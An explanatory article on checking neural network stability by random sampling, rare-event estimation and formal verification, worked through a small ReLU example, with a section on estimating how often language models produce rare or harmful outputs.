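# Checking the stability of neural networks by simulation and by formal verification

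## Stability properties and the possible outcomes of checking them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Engineers use neural networks to sort images, estimate the wear on a machine part or steer a vehicle. A network is stable around a given input if small changes to that input cause only small, permitted changes in the output. Engineers can check this by running the network on many sampled inputs near the given one, by searching for a nearby input with a bad output, or by trying to prove that no such input exists. Sampling and searching are forms of falsification, since they can refute a claim of stability but never prove it. Trying to prove stability is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and hardware.

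Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test points held back from training, but this accuracy puts no limit on the output a short distance from those points. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, point to adversarial samples, which are inputs with small alterations that produce large deviations in the output. The usual measures of software testing do not help much either. Engineers of conventional software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) points out that tests reach full coverage of a neural network too easily and that coverage does not detect unintended behaviour. Almost every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a handful of runs can execute every line.

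### Numerical outputs and classes

Take a network f with one numerical output and an input x. A stability property names an input region R around x and a tolerance t, and requires that

for every x′ in R: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t.

The region is often a box, in which each input component may vary by up to a stated amount. If the network has several outputs, the condition must hold for each of them.

In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) wrote a property of this kind at Airbus. Their networks predict 81 stresses in parts of an aircraft structure from 216 loads on it. Each load may vary by 5% in either direction. A predicted stress with a magnitude of 10 or less may change by at most 1, and a larger one by at most 5% of its value. For example, a prediction of 8 may become anything from 7 to 9, and a prediction of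 200 anything from 190 to 210. The band is fixed for small values because a purely proportional tolerance would shrink to almost nothing near zero. The numbers came from the safety requirements of specialists in aircraft structures. If any of the 81 outputs leaves its band, the property fails at that test point.

*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) defines a function g(x′) as the largest amount by which any output rises above its upper limit or falls below its lower one. The function is negative when every output is inside its limits. The property holds exactly when the maximum of g over the region is at most zero, so checking stability is an optimisation problem in which one searches for the worst violation.

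A very small network makes this concrete:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −0.5 and 0.5.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. For x at or above zero, the two terms differ by 1, so f(x) = 1. For x below zero, the second term is zero and f(x) = x + 1. Thus f(0) = 1 and the lowest output is 0.5, at the left end of the interval, so the true output range is [0.5, 1].

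Suppose the given input is 0 and the region is the whole interval. With a tolerance of 0.6, the output must stay between 0.4 and 1.6, and it does, with 0.1 to spare. With a tolerance of 0.4, it must stay between 0.6 and 1.4, and the property fails for every x below −0.4. At x = −0.45, for instance, the output is 0.55. The violating inputs make up a tenth of the interval, so an input drawn uniformly from it violates the property with probability 0.1. The maximum of g is −0.1 with the tolerance of 0.6 and 0.1 with the tolerance of 0.4. The network is the same in both cases, so saying that a network "is stable" has no definite meaning without a region and a tolerance.

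A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Its stability property requires the same class for every input in the region. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies two networks that help diagnose faults in satellite reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. Each network has one hidden layer of ten neurons and returns one of four labels: no anomaly of a certain type, or an anomaly at one of three levels of urgency. The property sets an interval for each input component and requires the target class to keep the highest score throughout, although the scores themselves may change considerably.

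A stable network can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "car" is perfectly stable, and if a network misclassifies x, a proof of stability shows only that it makes the same mistake throughout the region. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, therefore ties the use of a stability criterion to knowing the expected output beforehand. It also advises against stability properties for chaotic systems, where a small change in the input should produce a large change in the output.

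Most properties of this kind are local, which means they concern the area around one test point. In an example from the standard, every image made by rotating a correctly classified picture of a car by up to 5 degrees must also be labelled "car". A proof of this property covers no other picture in the test set. A global property covers all possible inputs. It is easier to state when the inputs are physical quantities with known limits, as in air traffic collision avoidance, than when they are pixels. The standard also allows an open-ended question: what is the largest region on which the network is stable? For the small network with tolerance 0.4, that region is the part of the interval from −0.4 upwards.

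### Stability, generalisation and robustness

Aviation engineers use these three words for different sets of inputs. The operational design domain, or operating domain, is the range of conditions for which they design the system. In Cofer's division, stability concerns perturbations around the data points, generalisation concerns inputs inside the operating domain but between the data points, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain. Suppose a network takes altitude as its input, its domain runs from 0 to 10,000 metres, and its developers have data at every 500 metres. Stability then concerns whether its output jumps between 3,000 and 3,010 metres, generalisation concerns its behaviour at 3,250 metres, and robustness concerns its behaviour at 9,995 metres.

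Proofs for small boxes around the data points don't cover the space between the boxes. Engineers can cover the whole domain with boxes, but this is practical only when the network has few inputs. A recorded talk on the website of the software company MathWorks presents one such method, from Collins Aerospace, which divides a bounded, low-dimensional input space into regions and formally checks that the network's error stays below a threshold in each region. Because this method limits the output's error rather than its variation, it also needs some definition of the correct output.

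The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides these properties a little differently. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has four separate objectives. The first concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, meaning how much replaced data points or labelling errors in the training set affect the result of training. The second concerns the stability of the trained model when its input fluctuates during operation, for example because of sensor noise. The third concerns robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera. The fourth is to verify the expected limits on generalisation with test data. EASA places adversarial test cases under robustness, whereas Cofer relates adversarial inputs to stability.

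Research papers add to the confusion by usually calling the classifier property "local robustness". Longuet and colleagues note that the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 calls the same property stability. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a progress report by the two bodies behind the draft, gave June 2026 as the target publication date and limited the first issue to models that do not keep learning in service. That limit matters because a proof applies to one fixed set of weights. Because the terms vary, a claim of "robustness" is hard to interpret without a formula that specifies which inputs may vary, how far, and what the output must do.

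Control engineers also call a system stable over time if it returns to its target state, or stays near it, after a disturbance. The classical proofs use Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease as the system moves. Stability over time and input-output stability do not imply each other. A steering network that always outputs zero meets every input-output stability property, but the vehicle drifts off the road. A simple thermostat switches from off to on after a tiny fall in temperature, which violates any tight tolerance on its output, but it keeps the room close to the set temperature.

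### Why a verifier receives the negated property

A stability property must hold for every x′ in a region of real numbers. The region contains infinitely many points, so no program can check them all individually, but a single violating input disproves the property. Verifiers, the programs that try to prove such properties, therefore work on the property's negation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the property as ψ(f(x)) being true for all x in a set X, and the verifier looks for an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false.

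For the small network with tolerance 0.4, the query consists of these constraints:

−0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, y = f(x), and either y < 0.6 or y > 1.4.

The values x = −0.45 and y = 0.55 meet all of them, so the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the property fails. With tolerance 0.6, the last constraint becomes "either y < 0.4 or y > 1.6". No x in the interval meets it, so the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds over the whole region. UNSAT is therefore the desired result. Without the negation, a solver could return x = 0 as a case in which the network behaves well, which would show nothing about the other inputs.

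To interpret a verifier's answer, one must know whether the query describes the desired behaviour or a violation of it, because the query looks much the same either way. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the new version of the standard language for such queries, includes a simple example in the older version. It lists limits on ten inputs and then one condition on the outputs, Y0 ≤ Y1. A person who took that condition for the desired behaviour would read the result backwards. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention used in the annual competition for verifiers, where a specification defines a counterexample. For a classifier, the query is a chain of alternatives, in which the first of the other classes wins, or the second, and so on, and the verifier must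 rule out all of them.

### The possible outcomes

According to ISO/IEC, formal methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Sampling and directed search add a fourth possible result, in which the run ends without finding a counterexample.

A counterexample is the easiest result to check, since anyone can run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues rely on this when two verifiers disagree. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so a tool that claims a violation must supply an input, which they run through the network themselves. Rounding errors complicate this check near the limits, so earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small margin. This margin can make a true property appear false. In the small network with a tolerance of exactly 0.5, the property holds because the lowest output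 is 0.5 and the requirement is 0.5 or more. If the forbidden condition is relaxed from y < 0.5 to y < 0.5001, x = −0.5 is wrongly accepted as a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's UNSAT answer only if it meets the original constraints with no margin.

A claim of proof cannot be checked by rerunning a single input, so its reliability depends on the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it would decide every property given enough time. According to Ducoffe and colleagues, an incomplete method either proves the property at a test point or reaches no conclusion, while a complete method either proves the property or establishes a violation, unless it runs out of time.

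When an incomplete verifier gives an inconclusive result, the usual cause is a loose estimate. Suppose a verifier computes guaranteed limits of 0 and 1.5 for the output of the small network. The limits are sound because they contain the true range of [0.5, 1]. The property with tolerance 0.6 requires an output of at least 0.4, so it is true, but the limits are too wide to prove it. The property with tolerance 0.4 requires an output of at least 0.6, so it is false, but the limits are also too wide to settle it and the verifier gives the same inconclusive result.

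Similarly, a search that finds no violation does not prove that a property holds. Tests at −0.3, 0 and 0.2 give outputs of 0.7, 1 and 1, which satisfy both tolerances, although one of the two properties is false. More samples would be less likely to miss the tenth of the interval where the violation occurs, but ordinary testing does not rule out a violation between the tested inputs.

| Method | Counterexample (SAT) | Proof (UNSAT) | Inconclusive | Nothing found |
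|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling or simulation | yes | no | – | yes |
| Directed search, such as an adversarial attack | yes | no | – | yes |
| Sound, incomplete verifier | no | yes | yes, if its limits are too loose or time runs out | – |
| Sound, complete verifier | yes | yes | yes, if time runs out | – |

The competition's scoring suggests how its organisers weigh these results. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, so a tool does better to leave a hard case undecided than to guess.

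Complete verification can take a long time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that earlier work on a verifier called Reluplex showed that deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete. For such problems, the running time of every known general method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Longuet and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou always reached an answer on the satellite networks, which have ten hidden neurons. On larger networks, even a complete verifier can exceed any practical time limit and leave the property undecided.

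## Random sampling and rare-event estimation

Plain Monte Carlo checking can be used on networks far too large for a verifier, because running even these networks on one input usually takes a fraction of a second. An engineer chooses a probability distribution over the input region, draws N inputs from it independently, runs the network on each and counts the number k that violate the property. The fraction k/N is an estimate of the violation probability p.

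The count shows whether counterexamples are rare or common, whereas a verifier's SAT answer shows only that at least one exists. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that many applications need this number more than a yes or no. For example, a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle will almost certainly have some violations, so the manufacturer has to decide whether they are rare enough to accept.

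The precision of the estimate depends on Np, the expected number of violations. The typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), which is 10% with 100 expected violations and 50% with four. When Np is far below 1, most runs contain no violations.

### What a run without violations shows

If the violation probability is p, one random input satisfies the property with probability 1 − p, and N independent inputs all satisfy it with probability (1 − p)^N. Suppose the engineer accepts a risk δ of being misled. A run without violations then rules out every value of p for which

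(1 − p)^N ≤ δ.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so this condition becomes roughly p ≥ ln(1/δ)/N. After a clean run, the engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that p is below about ln(1/δ)/N. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the bound is 3/N. At 99% it is 4.6/N. A confidence level of 95% means that if p were above 3/N, fewer than 5% of such runs would come out clean. It is not a 95% probability that the property holds.

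In the small network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), a tenth of the interval violates the property with tolerance 0.4. Twenty uniform samples all miss that tenth with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Bringing this risk below 5% takes 29 samples. With a violation probability of one in a million, it takes about 3 million samples, and with one in a billion, about 3 billion. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many inputs or weights the network has, which is the main advantage of sampling over proof.

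The bound applies only to the distribution that the engineer sampled. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, instead of a uniform one, the violating inputs lie at least four standard deviations from the mean, and p falls from 0.1 to about 0.00003. An engineer who draws 3,000 inputs from this normal distribution will probably see no violation and can correctly claim that p is below one in a thousand. That claim does not apply to a faulty sensor that always reads between −0.5 and −0.41, because every input in that range violates the property. Most of the studies of image and control networks below sample from a uniform distribution over a box, which is convenient but may not resemble the operating distribution, the distribution of inputs that the system will receive in use.

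### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting replaces a rare event with a sequence of more common ones. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier, and Webb and colleagues modified a later, adaptive version for neural networks. The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to violating the property, with s(x) ≥ 0 when it does. For a numerical output, the function g from the previous section can serve as s. For a classifier, s is the highest score the network assigns to any other class minus the score it assigns to the expected class.

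The program places intermediate levels L1 < L2 < … < 0 between ordinary inputs and violations. The violation probability is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 given s ≥ L1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level before 0).

If each factor is about 0.1, a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it, and six such factors reach one in a million. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

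1. Draw N inputs from the stated distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the level at the score that a fixed share of the inputs reach, for example the top tenth. If that score is above zero, set the level at zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or above the level.
4. Discard the inputs below the level and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
5. Move every input by a series of small random steps that keep it at or above the level.
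6. Return to step 2 with the new set, and stop when the level reaches zero.

The random steps are necessary because the refilled set consists largely of duplicates. Webb and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a nearby input. If the proposal falls below the current level or outside the region, the program rejects it and keeps the old input. Otherwise it accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how likely the new input is under the stated distribution compared with the old one. With a uniform distribution and symmetric steps, it accepts every proposal that stays inside the region and above the level. After enough steps, the inputs spread over the whole part of the region above the level, as the next factor requires. The program also adjusts the step size to keep the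 acceptance rate near 23%, since very small steps explore slowly and very large ones are nearly always rejected.

For the small network with a tolerance of 0.499, the property fails for x below −0.499, which is a thousandth of the interval. Plain sampling with 1,000 samples misses this region 37% of the time. Splitting first keeps the tenth of the samples with the lowest outputs, which lie roughly between −0.5 and −0.4, and spreads copies of them over that range. The lowest tenth of the copies lie below about −0.49, and another round reaches −0.499. Each round keeps about 100 of the 1,000 samples, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

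If the property holds, this procedure never stops on its own. In the small network with a tolerance of 0.6, for example, the score never exceeds −0.1, so the levels approach −0.1 while the running estimate falls tenfold in every round. Webb and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, P_min. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would also be below P_min, and the program stops and reports zero. With P_min at 10^−12 and a factor of 0.1 per round, this takes 13 rounds. The reported zero means only that the statistical estimate fell below P_min, so a violation may still exist.

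The splitting estimate is unbiased if the program can sample perfectly above each level, but a random walk of limited length only approximates this. The score must also rise towards the violations. Suppose the violating inputs form a tiny pocket surrounded by low scores, while scores across a large area elsewhere in the region rise to just below zero. The early rounds would fill the set with inputs from that area and discard those near the pocket. The program could then report an estimate of zero for a property that plain sampling, with enough draws, would refute.

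### The 500 collision-detection properties

Webb and colleagues tested the method against known answers on a small network that has six inputs and classifies two car trajectories as colliding or not colliding. Formal verification had already settled all 500 of the network's properties, finding counterexamples to 172 and proving the other 328. For each property, Webb and colleagues ran splitting with 10,000 inputs, keeping one tenth of them in each round and taking 1,000 random steps per input. They compared it with plain sampling of 10 billion inputs. Both methods drew uniformly from each property's region.

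| | Plain sampling, 10 billion draws | Multi-level splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Violable properties found, of 172 | 164 | 172 |
| Violable properties missed | 8 | 0 |
| Properties that hold, correctly given an estimate of zero, of 328 | 328 | 328 |
| Typical time per property | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |

By the 3/N rule, finding no violations in 10 billion samples puts the violation probability below 3 in 10 billion. The eight properties for which random sampling found no counterexample can therefore probably be violated only in extremely small parts of their regions. Splitting found counterexamples there with far fewer runs of the network.

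Both methods were certain to score perfectly on the 328 true properties, because they report a positive estimate only after finding a violating input, and a true property has none. All their errors are therefore missed violations. A program that always reported zero would be right on 328 of the 500 properties, or 66%, so the share of violable properties that a method misses is a better measure than overall accuracy. Plain sampling missed 8 of 172, or 4.7%.

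Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, its estimates agreed closely with those from splitting, and 30 repeated runs of splitting varied very little. For the rarest violations, formal verification confirms that counterexamples exist but cannot check the estimates of how common they are. When Webb and colleagues kept a quarter or half of the inputs in each round instead of a tenth, the estimates for rarer violations became biased, and correcting the bias required longer random walks.

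Splitting also ran on networks that the complete verifiers of the time could not handle. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, one estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for a plain run of 5 million samples, and the results agreed. Image classifiers have many more inputs than the collision network, so the random walks had to be longer to explore the input space. For handwritten digits, 250 steps per round gave acceptable accuracy, but small colour photographs, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more.

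In another experiment, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with an incomplete verifier by Wong and Kolter on 50 images of digits. Splitting always gives an estimate of zero for a stable image, so the share of images with a zero estimate is an upper limit on the share that are stable. The share that the verifier proves stable is a lower limit, so together the two methods bracket the true share even when neither can determine it. The cut-off was e^−250, roughly 10^−109, far below what plain sampling could check.

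Webb and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their method, which is that splitting may find no counterexamples if they lie in a set with probability below P_min, or even zero, such as a single point or a thin surface. This hardly matters if inputs arise by chance and the sampled distribution is the right one, because the system will almost never meet such a counterexample. An adversary, however, chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one counterexample, so the limit then matters a great deal. In that case, the distance to the nearest counterexample is more relevant than the number of them, and gradient-guided search, which follows the network's slopes toward a violation, suits the problem better.

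### Extrapolating from a fitted distribution

Some methods can estimate the probability of a violation even when none of the samples contains one. They fit a curve to the distribution of outputs from ordinary samples and calculate how much of the area under it lies beyond the limit. Levy and Katz (2021) present such a method for classifiers in *RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). They had in mind random disturbances, such as scratches on a camera lens, and aviation, where the most severe failures may occur no more than about once in a billion operating hours.

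RoMA draws about a thousand random perturbations of one image and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. It counts a failure only when this confidence exceeds a threshold, set at 60% in the experiments, on the reasoning that a system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. In one example, these confidences had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so RoMA gives this image a robustness score of about 96%.

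This calculation requires the confidences to follow a normal distribution, but they usually do not. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the confidences passed the Anderson–Darling test for normality for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. When the confidences fail, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each confidence c with (c^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln(c) if λ is zero, and chooses λ to make the data as close to normal as possible. If the transformed data still fail the test, RoMA returns no score. It completed 82% of its runs in one experiment and 90% in another.

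An engineer who skips the test can get wrong estimates, as the small network shows. Under uniform sampling, its output deviates from f(0) by 0.125 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.161. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation has 4.4% of its area beyond a deviation of 0.4, but the true violation probability is 10%. It also has 0.16% of its area beyond a deviation of 0.6, although no input deviates that far. Extrapolation can therefore give a positive violation probability for a property that holds, which counting violations among the samples never does.

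The Anderson–Darling test would reject this crude fit, but a normal curve can pass the test and still be wrong far from the data. Suppose a network's confidences follow a normal curve exactly, except that one perturbation in 100,000 falls into a small region where the network fails. A thousand samples miss that region 99% of the time. The data then pass the test, and the curve may put the failure probability at one in a billion when it is at least one in 100,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes that regulators use RoMA to certify AI systems, acknowledges that the score comes out too high if the samples miss a narrow failure region.

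Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA against Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into parts until it can compute the violating share exactly. On the six networks where Exact Count finished, RoMA's estimates were within about one percentage point of the exact values. The true violation probabilities on these networks ranged from 10.6% to 95%. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws would typically come within half a percentage point on any of them, so the comparison does not test extrapolation to rare events. On larger networks, including some for aircraft collision avoidance, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so there are no exact values to compare with RoMA's scores.

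In the same study, Levy and colleagues simulated typing errors in film reviews and measured how often two language models kept the correct label. The models' confidences failed the normality test even after the transformation, but the estimated scores of 94.44% and 93.94% were close to the exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Violations were again common, at 5% to 6%, which makes their rate easier to estimate than if they lay in the far tail of the curve.

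RoMA scores a network's robustness around a single image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend it in *gRoMA* to a whole class, such as airplanes, by averaging the scores of many correctly classified images. They tested 100 images per class on a network with about 800,000 parameters and obtained averages from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. For airplanes, they deliberately chose photographs of a single airliner type. The average applies to the class only if the images are a representative sample of it, and gRoMA cannot check this.

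gRoMA bounds its error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent values that each stay within a known range. For values between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n values exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 100 images and the study's 5% error margin, this limit is 61%, which is too high to be useful. Levy and colleagues report less than 0.16% for every class because they assumed a much narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the mean, which they justified with the normal distribution. The margin is also about ten times the highest failure rate they measured, 0.48%, so it is too wide to distinguish the classes from one another.

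Hoeffding's inequality generally requires many samples for rare events, because the margin t has to be as small as the probability in question. Levy and Perl suggest using it to certify a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. With values between 0 and 1 and no further assumptions, that takes about 2.3 × 10^18 samples. The bound for a run without violations requires only 4.6 billion.

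### Rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models face the same estimation problem on a larger scale, because a popular model answers so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average there is one harmful answer a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A test that finds no harmful answers in 10,000 puts the probability per answer below 0.0003, which would still allow up to 300 harmful answers a day.

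*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on rare events whose probabilities had already been measured. The tests used three small language models and eight simple distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish words. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The rare event was that one particular token received the highest score. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

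Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling. The program draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each hit by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one to correct for the change. In the small network with tolerance 0.499, one could sample only between −0.5 and −0.4. On average, one sample in 100 would then violate the property, and each hit would have a weight of 0.1, so the estimate would be 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the correct value. If the new distribution excludes any violating inputs, the estimate will be too low. Wu and Hilton built their distributions from the model's gradients, which indicate the tokens that raise the target's score.

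Their other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The simplest treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as normally distributed, much as RoMA treats confidences. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each sample's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

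Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the decomposition. The normal curve did barely better than giving the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which can be infeasible. For example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen value of a cryptographic hash function, but the probability of that value is easy to estimate if one treats the output as random.

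*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multi-level splitting to the same test. Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small random amounts, so the method moves through the activations just before the model's final step. As with image classifiers, it tracks the target's score minus the highest of the other scores. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no examples and returned zero. The decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the true values on average, but its accuracy varied more from token to token.

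The best method therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting matched or beat the decomposition on all three models. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition did better because its estimates are biased upward. The reference values for such rare events are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

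Moving from inputs to activations also has drawbacks. When the method of Webb and colleagues gives a positive estimate, it also provides an input that violates the property. Parulekar and Liu's program may reach activations that no text can produce, so a positive estimate doesn't show that the event can happen. The program also samples from a curve fitted to real activations, so its estimates can be wrong where the curve fits poorly. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a source of diagnostic evidence, not as certification.

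These experiments concern a single output token and artificial text. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study more realistic behaviour, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and forecast how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability q for every query in a test set and convert it to the score −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 test queries, they can then extend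 the line to estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A normal curve fitted to the scores of all the test queries was too low 72% of the time. The normal curve also did poorly in Wu and Hilton's test, since the bulk of the data determines its shape and the rare cases have little influence on it. Jones and colleagues' method instead fits a line through ten points, and this line can change considerably with the choice of test queries. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

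Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and estimate the probability of a harmful answer. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To avoid so many runs, they use importance sampling with an unsafe copy of the model. They add a fixed vector to the copy's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Ordinary rewording of a question, with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude,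 so an estimate for one wording does not reliably apply to another.

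## Formal proof over a whole input region

A verifier computes with whole sets of inputs rather than one input at a time, as sampling does, so a single calculation can cover infinitely many points. The simplest such sets are intervals. Interval bound propagation starts with an interval for each input variable and computes, layer by layer through to the output, an interval guaranteed to contain each neuron's value.

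### Interval bounds on the small network

Most layers compute weighted sums and then apply ReLU. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the program takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. For the highest value it does the reverse. If W⁺ holds the positive weights of a layer, W⁻ the negative ones and b the constants that the layer adds, then inputs between l and u give sums between

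W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program simply applies it to both ends.

In the small network from the earlier sections, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between −0.5 and 0.5, the calculation has three steps:

1. The first hidden unit receives x + 1, which lies in [0.5, 1.5]. ReLU leaves this interval unchanged.
2. The second hidden unit receives x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. ReLU turns this into [0, 0.5].
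3. The output is the first unit minus the second, so it lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

These are the limits from the first section that were too loose to prove the property with tolerance 0.6, which requires an output between 0.4 and 1.6.

An output of 0 would require both units to equal 0.5, but the first does so only at x = −0.5 and the second only at x = 0.5. The interval calculation does not account for both units depending on the same x. This loss of precision occurs even without ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁ and lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

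The error tends to grow with depth. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the intermediate bounds in a tighter method with intervals. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the output bounds barely changed. With four layers they moved by up to about 6, and with six layers by nearly 800, which makes the bounds useless for most properties.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can recover the lost precision by dividing the region. Suppose it splits the interval at 0. On the left half, from −0.5 to 0, the first unit lies in [0.5, 1] and the second is always 0, so the output lies in [0.5, 1]. On the right half, the first unit lies in [1, 1.5] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the output lies in [0.5, 1.5]. Both output intervals fit between 0.4 and 1.6, and the two halves cover every input, which proves the property.

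Branch and bound repeats this idea as often as necessary:

1. Compute output bounds for a region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, the region needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bounds suggest the worst violation. If the output really violates the property, return that input as a counterexample and stop.
4. If it does not, split the region and add the parts to a list.
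5. Take the next region from the list. If the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

With a tolerance of 0.4, the small network's output must be at least 0.6. The lower bound for the left half is 0.5, at x = −0.5. Running the network there gives exactly 0.5, so the verifier returns that point as a counterexample.

When a counterexample exists, the order in which a verifier takes regions from the list can greatly affect how quickly it finds one. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) work through a network with two inputs whose first bound misses the requirement by 2.1. The suggested counterexample is a false alarm, so the region is split in half. The bounds for the two halves miss by 2 and 1.8, and their suggested counterexamples are also false alarms. A verifier that works in order of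 arrival then splits both halves. Their program, Oliva, splits the worse half first, finds a real counterexample there and avoids two bound calculations. On 690 problems with image classifiers, it was up to 80 times faster than existing methods, with the largest gains on properties that fail. If a property holds, the verifier has to check every region anyway, so a better order helps little.

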